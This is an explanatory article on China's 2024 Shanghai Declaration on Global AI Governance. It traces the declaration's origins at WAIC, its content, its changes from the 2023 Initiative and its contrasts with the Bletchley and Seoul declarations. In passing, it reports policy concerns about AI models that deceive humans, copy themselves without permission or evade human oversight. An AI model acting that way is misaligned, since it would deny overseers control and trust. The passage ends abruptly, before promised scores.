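# The 2024 Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance

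## What is the Shanghai Declaration, and who issued it?

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is a non-binding statement about how the world should develop artificial intelligence (AI), keep it safe and govern it across borders. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced it on 4 July 2024 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018. The English text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), appeared on the city government's website a day later. It has roughly a thousand words in five parts: AI development, AI safety, the governance system, public participation, and quality of life. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes the declaration as a way to extend and carry out the principles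 of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023.

The declaration creates no legal duties. It has no signatures, no procedure for joining, no deadlines and no body to monitor compliance. Most of its sentences open with "We", as in "We agree", "We will" or "We encourage", and usually state intentions so general that it would be hard to tell when someone had failed to carry them out.

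### The 2024 conference

China Daily reported that the 2023 WAIC focused on industry cooperation. For 2024 the organisers renamed the event the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance and added a diplomatic programme. It remained a trade fair as well. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024), companies signed 24 industrial projects worth over 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion), and more than 1,300 prominent guests attended from over 50 countries.

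Eight central bodies and the city hosted the event. UNIDO (2024), the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, lists the four ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and technology, and industry and information technology, along with the state planning commission, the central internet regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), an announcement from two weeks earlier, gives nine central bodies plus the city, perhaps because its writer counted the city twice. At the press conference it covers, Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry said China wanted to respect policy differences among nations and still "form a broad international consensus".

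Li Qiang, China's premier and its second-ranked official, gave the opening speech. No one of that rank had attended before 2024, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out; Concordia AI is an organisation that follows AI safety work in China. The official summary, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), contains three proposals:

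- Countries should cooperate on innovation. They should do research together, let data cross borders, trade equipment freely and keep supply chains stable.
- They should spread the benefits. That means cheap AI services for small firms and ordinary people, and capacity-building for developing countries. Capacity-building, a term that recurs throughout Chinese AI diplomacy, is help in gaining the skills, computing power, data and institutions needed to use and govern AI.
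- They should coordinate their rules and technical standards, and set up an "international mechanism with universal participation".

Li dwelt on the second point, saying that around 2.5 billion people were still offline and that many developing countries had not really benefited from AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Chinese Premier warns* (2024). The official summary covers risks only in general terms. Li named law, security, employment and ethics as areas where AI raises new problems, and asked that AI remain "safe, reliable, and controllable".

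Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries also held a roundtable at the conference, the first of its kind at WAIC. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), they discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, roughly the limits that AI development should not cross. Concordia AI reports the roundtable separately from the declaration, which it attributes to the conference.

### Who "we" are

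The declaration appears to be a proposal that its issuers wanted others to take up. No list of governments comes with it, and in the last paragraph "we" look forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists, industry and others, which would be an odd request if they had already agreed. The wording still resembles a communiqué negotiated by several governments. It is in the first person plural throughout, and "we" agree to share policies on testing and certifying AI, resolve to strengthen cybersecurity, and "decide to jointly combat" the use of AI for disinformation. Much of this is work for governments.

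Accounts from the first days disagree on who issued the declaration. The foreign ministry's summary credits the conference in its only sentence on the matter. So do Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *共同走向更加美好的智能未来*, a Chinese-language commentary from the state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese clauses they quote closely match the English, and they mention no signatories either. *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024), from Xinhua's English service, treats the declaration as the country's own, saying that "China" sets out its views in it. The Shanghai journalist Zhu (2024), in *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, likewise described it as "representing China's stance". China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), which the central government republished on its website, says the city released it, as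 do Jin and Qian (2024) in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*.

These versions conflict less than they seem to. Central ministries and the city ran the conference jointly. Concordia AI (2024), whose staff attended the ceremony, names Chen as the person who announced the declaration, and Chen is a national as well as a local official because he sits on the 24-member Politburo at the top of the party. Chinese authorities most likely wrote the text and released it in the conference's name with the central government's approval, though which office drafted it is not public.

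There is also no public record of other states negotiating the declaration, and none of these accounts names a foreign government that endorsed it. Xinhua came closest, reporting that attendees from across the world had "widely endorsed" China's proposal for AI governance. The only outsiders it quoted were the chief executive of the American software company Synopsys, an analyst at a Washington consultancy and Brazil's deputy consul-general in Shanghai. They spoke about cooperation or the state of AI in general, and none of their quoted remarks mentioned the declaration. The Chinese foreign ministry singled out three foreign guests, the president of Brazil's supreme court and the heads of two international organisations, UNIDO and the New Development Bank, none of whom could have committed a government.

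Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, considers the absence of members a strength. She argues that documents like the declaration do not limit cooperation to "membership", so any country or company can take part. That describes the text fairly, but the absence of members also means that nobody outside China is on record as having accepted anything in it. Concordia AI considered the practical effect of a plan released at WAIC a year later uncertain because it was issued in the conference's name and not directly by the central government, and the same doubt applies equally to the declaration.

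### Chips, rules and the United Nations

Li's request for free trade in equipment was clearly aimed at US export controls. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States restricts the sale of the best ones to China. AFP's *Chinese premier calls for international AI cooperation* (2024), published on the day of the speech, noted that the US government had also revoked licences for some chip exports that spring. Chinese officials and state media describe such controls with a phrase borrowed from American policy, "small yard, high fence", meaning tight protection around a limited set of technologies. The declaration contains a milder version of the complaint, a line about avoiding "technical barriers". In July 2026 Xi was still objecting at WAIC to the "overstretching" of national security concerns, according to AP's *China's Xi calls for step up of global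 effort in AI* (2026).

A second grievance was about who writes the rules. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would shut China out of international AI governance. He sees this worry as one reason China attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and signed its Bletchley Declaration, regardless of what Chinese leaders thought of the contents. At WAIC, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke against exclusionary alliances and any country dictating rules alone. At a forum the next day, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who advises the government, said more gently that China wanted a place in global discussions and would include others in its own.

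China had achieved the most at the United Nations. On 1 July, three days before the conference opened, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution China had proposed on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. The United States and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution covers technology sharing, training data in more languages, the digital divide and safeguards against malicious use. In March the Assembly had adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. China's UN ambassador called the two resolutions complementary.

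Li cited the July resolution in his speech. He Yin (2024) went further in *2024 World AI Conference*, a commentary for the party newspaper People's Daily, and took the resolution's adoption as proof that exclusive blocs in AI ran against the trend of the times. The vote does not prove this, since the US government co-sponsored the resolution and kept its chip controls. It does show broad agreement on helping poorer countries with AI. Like the declaration, General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but this one went through a procedure in which governments put their names to the text.

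### Anquan and the Chinese debate on extreme risks

The second part of the declaration is titled "Maintaining AI safety" in English. The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan* (安全), also means "security", so translators have to choose. In the foreign ministry's English version of Li's speech, China had "attached great importance to the security and governance of AI", while in UNIDO's version of the same sentence, it "highly emphasized the governance of AI safety". Sheehan explains that, depending on context, *anquan* can refer to protecting models from hackers, keeping politically sensitive content off the internet, or preventing catastrophe.

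English-speaking specialists often use "AI safety" to mean only the last of these. They worry that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could help people build weapons or escape human control. So a Chinese official who speaks in favour of AI *anquan* may not share that concern.

By mid-2024 many leading Chinese scientists did. Sheehan traces the change to around 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, who runs a major state laboratory and was then the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on AI systems that improve themselves until they far exceed human abilities. He and his co-authors argued that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the subject into public discussion. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist,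 and Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In it they warned of human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI, including autonomous replication, deception of humans and assistance with weapons development.

Chinese research on frontier AI safety also grew. Concordia AI counted about 18 papers a month from Chinese institutions in 2024, up from about seven in 2023. Universities produced most of them, while the leading companies produced relatively few.

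At the conference, 15 of 107 forums covered safety and governance, up from 10 of 133 the previous year. Wenhui Daily (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, reported on one about international cooperation against "extreme risks", where speakers differed over how urgent these risks were. Gao thought that AI was still far from matching humans in all areas. Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted safety to advance at the same pace as capability, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, proposed reserving 10% of research and development for safety. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan preferred to separate immediate risks from uncertain future ones, and argued that China, as a "leading follower", needed regulation that helped the technology grow.

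Officials' beliefs are harder to establish. For years party leaders had wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but in Sheehan's reading they mostly meant national security and sovereign control. China's first rules on algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations meant to police content. There were also signs of a broader concern. An expert committee of the science ministry wrote in 2021 that AI must always stay under human control, Xi's 2023 Initiative repeated the principle, and Li called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024.

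Two weeks after the declaration, the party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" at a major policy meeting, the Third Plenum. The clause appears beside passages on disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity, which led Sheehan to conclude that the party was thinking of large-scale threats to the public. The official explainer made this less clear by listing employment and privacy and leaving out frontier risks, though a later People's Daily article did discuss the safety of large models. Sheehan judged that the party's exact concerns remained unclear, and that its leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. He quotes a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institute for International Studies told Jin and Qian that the declaration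 also puts development before security, which is rare among AI initiatives.

Official policy has since become more specific. On 29 June 2026, a meeting of China's cabinet under Li called for better AI testing and certification systems. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controls on the release of new models.

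## What does the declaration say, and what does it add to China's 2023 Initiative?

The declaration begins with development, as Lu pointed out, but safety gets about as much space. Excluding the preamble and a closing appeal, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text has 30 sentences. Ten are about development, ten are about safety and ten are about other subjects.

### Development

The first part covers research, data, employment, training and the use of AI in industry, starting with manufacturing, logistics and mining. In one sentence the issuers promise "cooperation platforms" for passing on technology, "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and the avoidance of "technical barriers". The infrastructure is presumably the data centres, chips and networks that AI runs on. In trade law, technical barriers are usually product standards that keep out foreign goods, but Chinese state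 media linked the phrase to American chip controls. Yu and colleagues quote the sentence shortly after condemning the use of technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions to block development.

The Shanghai Declaration supports a "free and orderly flow of data in accordance with the law". The legal condition weakens this commitment considerably, since a government that orders companies to keep data inside its borders could accept the clause as it stands. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of his speech, Li called for data to cross borders and added no such condition. The declaration's sentence on data flow also opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", a phrase that is unclear in English and may refer to training data that leave out some groups or languages.

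The declaration also calls on all countries to ensure "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" for every country in developing and using AI. Under such a rule, the United States could hardly sell its best chips to allies but not to China. These rights belong to states, and although the declaration has clauses on individuals' privacy, it has none on human rights.

Under the last clause of this part, suppliers should obey the laws of the country that receives their AI product and respect its economic and social system, religion, culture and values. An American chatbot sold in China would follow Chinese content rules, and a Chinese one sold in Germany would follow German law. Companies generally have to obey local law already, so the legal half adds little. The half about values goes further and could constrain Chinese companies too. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, worries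 that Chinese language models might censor material on liberal norms, such as the right to protest, wherever people use them. Read literally, the clause would count against such censorship in a country that values protest.

### Safety

The safety part of the declaration starts with data security and privacy. It then calls for AI technologies "that can be reviewed, monitored and traced". The declaration does not define these terms, but they roughly mean that someone should be able to inspect a system, watch it in use and work out afterwards where a result came from. It also calls for countries to test AI according to its level of risk, so software for diagnosing cancer, for example, would face stricter checks than software for recommending songs. It does not specify what the levels are or who would set them.

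Most of the rest of the declaration is about misuse. It resolves to prevent hacking and to keep terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from using AI for illegal activities. It also resolves to "jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation, within international and domestic law. Because domestic law applies, each government could decide what counts as disinformation. In states that censor political speech, the clause might cover much more than fake videos.

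This part of the declaration does not specifically address AI that copies itself or helps people build weapons, although Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on red lines against both in March 2024.

### Governance, public participation and well-being

The third part of the declaration calls for a global AI governance mechanism and supports the United Nations as its "main channel". That would make smaller forums such as the G7 or Britain's safety summit secondary. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a 2023 analysis of China's position, writes that the UN appeals to China because developing nations "call the shots" there, unlike in the G7 or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Basu notes that China used the words "main channel" again in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The declaration also encourages companies, research institutes, social organisations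 and individuals to take part in AI governance.

Two of the fourth part's three sentences are about teaching people about AI and its safety. In the other, the issuers agree to set up public consultations, surveys and similar methods "to include the public in decision-making on AI". The fifth part has three sentences on using AI for sustainable development, healthcare, education and care of the elderly, followed by the closing appeal.

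### How firm are the commitments?

The opening verb of each sentence gives a first idea of how much the issuers were prepared to promise.

| Opening verb | Sentences | Who must act | How compliance would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will" | 9 | "We", without names | Two sentences promise cooperation platforms or mechanisms; the others have no clear test |
| "We agree" | 7 | "We", without names | One sentence promises public consultation; the others have no clear test |
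| "We are committed", "resolve", "decide" | 4 | "We", without names | No clear test |
| "We encourage", "We call upon" | 5 | Mostly countries, companies and other outsiders | New laws or testing systems would be visible, but are optional |
| "We advocate", "respect", "recognize", "attach great importance" | 5 | Mostly nobody in particular | Mostly statements of attitude |

The declaration is non-binding, and none of its 30 sentences contains a date. In 20 of them, "we" undertake to do something. In nine of those 20, the undertaking is at least partly to "promote" something, and a government could stop doing that without anyone being able to prove it.

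The sentence promising cooperation platforms and fairly distributed infrastructure begins with "We will establish", as firm an opening as any in the declaration. However, "we" could be the conference, the city, the Chinese government or everyone who later responds to the appeal. The promise of platforms is easy to keep. Zhu reported that at the same opening ceremony, UNIDO's alliance on AI in manufacturing announced a centre of excellence in Shanghai, intended to improve global cooperation. If that counts as a cooperation platform, the issuers kept this part of their promise the same day. Nobody could show whether the promise of fair distribution had been kept, because the declaration doesn't specify whether fair means by population, by need or by price, or who should distribute the infrastructure.

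In its sentence on testing, the declaration encourages countries, "in light of their national conditions", to make laws and norms, and to set up risk-based testing and ethical review of science and technology. This task clearly falls to governments, and anyone could check whether a country has a testing system. But the verb is only "encourage", and the words about national conditions let a government decide that it doesn't need such a system yet, so a country that does nothing has broken no promise. China's cabinet called for better testing and certification in June 2026, almost two years after the declaration, and was not late by its terms.

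The declaration therefore uses the firm verb for a vague task and the soft verb for a specific one. The sentence on public consultation is a partial exception, because it uses "agree to establish" for something people can see, a consultation or survey. But the declaration does not specify which decisions the public would be consulted on, or in which country.

Non-binding agreements can still put pressure on governments if officials have to report on progress or meet again to review it. The declaration provides for no review, budget or named new body. The declaration's closing paragraph says that implementation "requires our joint efforts" and calls for positive responses and joint action, but it sets out no steps.

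### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The day before, the US Commerce Department had extended its controls on AI chips to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800, according to International Business Times. Chinese state media used the timing to criticise the US, and Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasts Chinese openness with an American "blockade".

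But the complaint was older than the new controls. Huang traces it to a Chinese position paper of November 2022 and a July 2023 speech at the UN Security Council, in which China's ambassador criticised "exclusive small clubs". Huang also points out that the timing of the announcement, two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit, helped China set the tone.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has a short introduction and eleven points, including respect for sovereignty, military AI, open-source technology, testing by risk level, privacy, bias, ethics and help for developing countries. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) groups the Initiative's proposals under development, security and governance. The declaration's first three parts cover the same subjects in the same order.

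China sent the Initiative to the UN within a week. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The UN issued it on 30 October under five agenda items, including one on the convention against biological weapons, which the Initiative does not mention. Governments often send documents to the UN in this way, and circulation involves no vote, so it is not evidence that other countries agreed with the Initiative.

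The Initiative is less state-centred than some later accounts suggest. Its introduction welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims that the Initiative leaves international cooperation on AI to countries alone. The same paper reports that about 40 states, mainly from the Global South, took part in workshops on the Initiative, though the complete list was never officially made public.

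### What changed between the two texts

Much of the declaration comes from the Initiative, some of it almost word for word. "Reviewed, monitored and traced" is in both, as are the equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, testing by risk level, the clause on terrorists and the use of AI to prevent AI risks. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | Shanghai Declaration | Change |
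|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | "Controllability" as a general aim; human supervision when AI is used against AI risks | Softened |
| Exclusive groups | Opposed by name | No mention | Dropped |
| Unilateral coercive measures | Opposed, along with technological monopolies | "Avoid technical barriers" | Softened |
| Military AI | Major countries especially should be prudent | No mention | Dropped |
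| Open source | AI technologies should be publicly available on open-source terms | A general "spirit of openness" and some sharing of technology | Softened |
| International body | Support for UN discussions on an institution | A global "mechanism", with the UN as main channel | Reworded |
| Employment | No mention | "Closely watch and mitigate" the effects | Added |
| Public consultation | No mention | Consultations and surveys | Added |
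| Infrastructure | No mention | Fair distribution | Added |

The declaration is milder than the Initiative on the United States. In the Initiative, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries, and accuses unnamed governments of disrupting the AI supply chain. The declaration includes none of this language. Chinese officials still held these views, since Ma Zhaoxu attacked exclusionary alliances at the conference itself. The declaration was probably worded so that foreign companies and scientists could welcome it without taking sides against the United States.

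The change on human control matters more for safety. The Initiative's rule on human control has no exceptions and applies to the organisations that develop AI. The declaration mentions "human decision-making and supervision" only in a sentence on the much narrower subject of using AI to manage the risks of AI. China still supported the principle at the conference, where, according to Xinhua, the science minister, Yin Hejun, described constant human oversight of AI as a clear consensus. But the commitment in the declaration is weaker than the one China had already published.

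Some smaller omissions follow the same pattern. The Initiative says developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, and should avoid bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. The declaration has neither requirement, unless the phrase about "discriminatory" data training covers the second. It also replaces the Initiative's "agile governance" with "agile self-discipline norms for the industry", meaning voluntary rules that companies can adapt quickly. The Initiative explicitly calls for assistance to developing countries. The declaration mentions them only once, to call for their greater representation, though its clauses on infrastructure, technology transfer and training would benefit them.

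The declaration's rule about obeying local law is also softer than the Initiative's, and the difference is greater in Chinese. The foreign ministry's Chinese text of the Initiative includes a phrase, missing from the English, that suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction, which means letting local courts and regulators deal with them if something goes wrong. The declaration's English text only calls for abiding by local laws.

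Military AI may have been left out because China already had a separate position paper on it, which Cai lists alongside the two documents. The change on an international body is harder to classify. The Initiative supports "discussions" about setting up an institution, while the declaration advocates establishing a "mechanism", which might be no more than a regular meeting. This is close to the "international mechanism" that Li requested in his speech.

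The English Initiative uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety", and the declaration went back to "safety" nine months later. This difference is probably only a matter of translation, since *anquan* covers both words. Huang thought the Initiative's wording might show China moving away from safety and ethics towards more practical concerns, but the choice of English term is weak evidence of a change in policy, and the Initiative has a whole point headed "We should put ethics first".

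### Does the declaration implement the Initiative?

In the official People's Daily, He described the conference as a whole as an important step to "implement" the Initiative. Akin's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the declaration itself as a "further refinement and implementation" of the Initiative. Cai similarly credits the declaration with "concrete strategies" for cooperation.

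Whether the declaration implements the Initiative depends on what implementation means. In November 2023 Gao Lin, an official at China's internet regulator, explained how he wanted to put the Initiative into practice. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, he suggested using it to guide technical standards, including it in international exchanges, discussing it at major events and promoting it on various platforms. The declaration implements the Initiative in this sense, since it spread the Initiative's ideas at a major event. But implementing a policy ordinarily means doing what it proposes, and the declaration assigns no tasks, sets no risk levels for the testing system and contains no plan for an international institution.

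The declaration extends China's 2023 Initiative to new subjects with its clauses on jobs, data, infrastructure and public consultation. On safety, it is mostly a shorter and looser version of what China had already proposed. The Initiative also had no institutions for a later text to improve. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study of 15 AI governance bodies and documents, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) gave the Initiative one point out of five for formal organisation, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The declaration, which is not among the 15 cases, also lacks the last four.

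China still cites the Initiative first. Kong (2025), in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, a briefing from Singapore, treats the two texts as a pair, but Chinese sources have not always done so. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group, lists China's main AI governance documents as the Initiative, two versions of a domestic safety framework and the 2025 Action Plan, but leaves out the declaration. China's contribution on AI to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, sent the same month, opens with the text of the Initiative (China, 2025).

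## How does it compare with the Bletchley and Seoul declarations?

Eight months before the Shanghai Declaration, China agreed to a rather different text on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration. It came out of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration on the first day. The list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

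South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, six weeks before WAIC. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three documents. Leaders met by video on the first day and adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, which covers cooperation in safety research. Ministers met in person on the second day and issued the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. Ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' texts, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, but China is on neither list.

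### China at Seoul

China could not sign the Seoul Declaration at the meeting that adopted it. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, says China "refrained from signing" the declaration, which suggests that China turned down an offer.

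China's position had been awkward at Bletchley too. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants on the second day, and China does not appear in the official group photograph. However, the Japan Times (2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, attended that day's ministerial meeting.

The Ministerial Statement differs because Chinese officials were at the meeting. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the close of the summit, confirms that China took part in person and joined the discussions on AI safety. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and Landi's *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024) both report that China was present but did not join the agreement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South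 Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but the official list contradicts this.

None of these accounts explains why China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The statement's references to human rights cannot fully explain it, since China had accepted similar language at Bletchley. The statement went further than Bletchley in other ways, for example by having governments promote outside evaluations of risky frontier models, and China may have objected to that. Not signing is also weak evidence of hostility. Brazil and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and did not sign the Ministerial Statement either, although the EU's signature partly covers Ireland. China signed the statement from the next summit, in Paris in 2025.

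Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, was one of 16 companies that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul (Yang, 2024, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, China Daily). The companies agreed to publish how they assess the risks of their models and which risks they consider "intolerable". They also promised not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks under those limits (*Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*, The Star, 2024), which is a more demanding promise than any in the Shanghai Declaration.

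The commitments were voluntary, however. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes compliance worldwide as "patchy" and reports that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the three declarations by subject. It also includes the Seoul Ministerial Statement because the Seoul leaders' declaration is short and the ministers' statement has most of the detail on risks.

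| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | Shanghai Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Main subject, with eight mentions | Two mentions in the Declaration; central to the Ministerial Statement's part on safety | No mention |
| Catastrophic harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Ministerial Statement only: "severe risks" | No mention |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Ministerial Statement only: models that "evade human oversight" | "Controllability" as a general aim |
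| Biological misuse | Special concern about biotechnology | Ministerial Statement only: help with chemical or biological weapons | No mention |
| Cyber misuse | Special concern about cybersecurity | Ministerial Statement only: attacks on AI models themselves | Hacking and malware |
| Duties of developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" at the frontier, including safety testing | "Particular responsibility"; Ministerial Statement adds outside evaluations | Accountability "in the use of AI technologies"; industry self-discipline |
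| Human rights | Protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms | The same, with "democratic values" in the Declaration | No mention |
| Sovereignty | Room for "national circumstances" | Ministerial Statement: action within "respective jurisdictions" | "Independent development"; respect for local laws and values |
| Development and access | Capacity-building for developing countries | Bridging "AI and digital divides"; joint research and training | Technology transfer and fair distribution of infrastructure |
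| Preferred forum | Existing forums and further AI safety summits | AI summits, with the UN, G7, G20, OECD and others | The UN as "main channel" |
| Follow-up | A summit in 2024 and a research network | A summit in France, a network of safety institutes and proposals on risk thresholds | No procedure |

The declarations differ most in what "safety" covers. At Bletchley, governments were "especially concerned" about risks from frontier AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Shanghai Declaration, in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text, attaches importance to AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection".

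The rest of the Shanghai Declaration's part on safety is similar. Of its ten sentences, two are about data and privacy, four about regulation and testing, and four about cybersecurity and misuse. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI summarised the declaration as "advocating preventing AI misuse for hacking and by terrorists". Most of these dangers come from people misusing AI. The Bletchley Declaration also covers the possibility that a model does something its developers did not intend, because they do not fully understand what it can do.

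The Shanghai Declaration uses the word "controllability" twice. The word could in principle cover models that act against human wishes, but nothing in the declaration ties it to them, and Chinese officials had used it for years in a broader sense. The seventh sentence of the safety part calls for more secure and reliable systems, which is also compatible with concern about frontier AI but would apply equally to other systems, such as a bank's fraud detector.

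The Shanghai Declaration has a whole part on safety, but it leaves out the risks that China had recognised at Bletchley eight months earlier. Britain organised its summit specifically around frontier AI, while the Shanghai conference had a much wider subject. That difference explains the declaration's sections on education and the elderly, but not the omission from its part on safety. Frontier risks had remained part of Chinese discussion in the meantime. At the ministers' meeting in Seoul, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, urged governments to reaffirm the Bletchley Declaration and agree on red lines. He also wanted continuous testing in every country that develops frontier AI, and shared procedures for when a model crosses a red line. He pointed out that a Chinese government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories already ran safety tests.

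China later addressed the omitted risks. Soon after the declaration, a Chinese standards body issued a safety framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi spoke in July 2026 of the need to "forestall loss of control".

The leaders' Seoul Declaration is closer to Shanghai on this point than its reputation suggests. It does not mention catastrophe, biological weapons or loss of control. Its connection to frontier safety is its support for the company commitments, the safety institutes and their joint research. The ministers were much more specific, describing models that could help "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that could deceive people and copy themselves without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds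 at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

### What the texts have in common

The declarations agree on testing, though in rather general terms. At Bletchley, governments supported "risk-based policies" and accepted that countries might classify risks differently according to "national circumstances". The Shanghai Declaration's clause on testing by risk level gives governments similar freedom. The Seoul Ministerial Statement includes plans to share best practices and evaluation data, and the Shanghai Declaration includes an agreement to share "policies and practices" on testing and certification.

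The Bletchley and Shanghai declarations both mention disinformation. All of the texts support international cooperation and the use of AI for sustainable development. Some of the economic passages are also very similar. The ministers in Seoul wanted AI in "manufacturing, logistics, and finance", and the Shanghai Declaration lists manufacturing, logistics and mining.

All of them also address developing countries. The Bletchley Declaration welcomes policies that help these countries build AI capacity, and the Seoul ministers promised joint research and training. The Shanghai Declaration also treats access as a matter of fairness between states. Its clauses on infrastructure and technical barriers concern who owns the means of making AI, while the Bletchley and Seoul texts mostly concern skills, research and participation. A country could follow all of the Bletchley Declaration's provisions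 on developing countries and still restrict its chip exports.

The declarations differ more sharply on rights. The Seoul leaders wanted to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that is absent from the Bletchley Declaration and that China would probably have struggled to accept. But China did accept references to human rights and fundamental freedoms at Bletchley, so their absence from the Shanghai Declaration reflects a choice of emphasis rather than a limit on what China would sign.

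None of these documents is legally binding. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada criticised the Seoul texts for lacking clear regulatory targets or specific criteria for assessing safety, and much the same criticism applies to Shanghai. But the Bletchley and Seoul texts were part of a process that included meetings and institutions. The United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes at the first summit, and CSIS counted Japan, South Korea and Canada among the countries that had done the same by the second. The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on advanced AI, with an interim version published in time for Seoul. These bodies could do some of the work that the declarations only describe.

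### Measuring the difference

Guey and colleagues tried to put such differences on a single scale. They gave each body or document in their study 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a document leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score towards rights and safety. China's 2023 Initiative scored +1.5, the Bletchley Declaration −1.0 and the Seoul Declaration −0.5. At the extremes, a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies scored +2.0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2.0.

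Guey and colleagues did not score the Shanghai Declaration. The scores below illustrate how their method might apply to it, and other readers could reasonably choose different ones.

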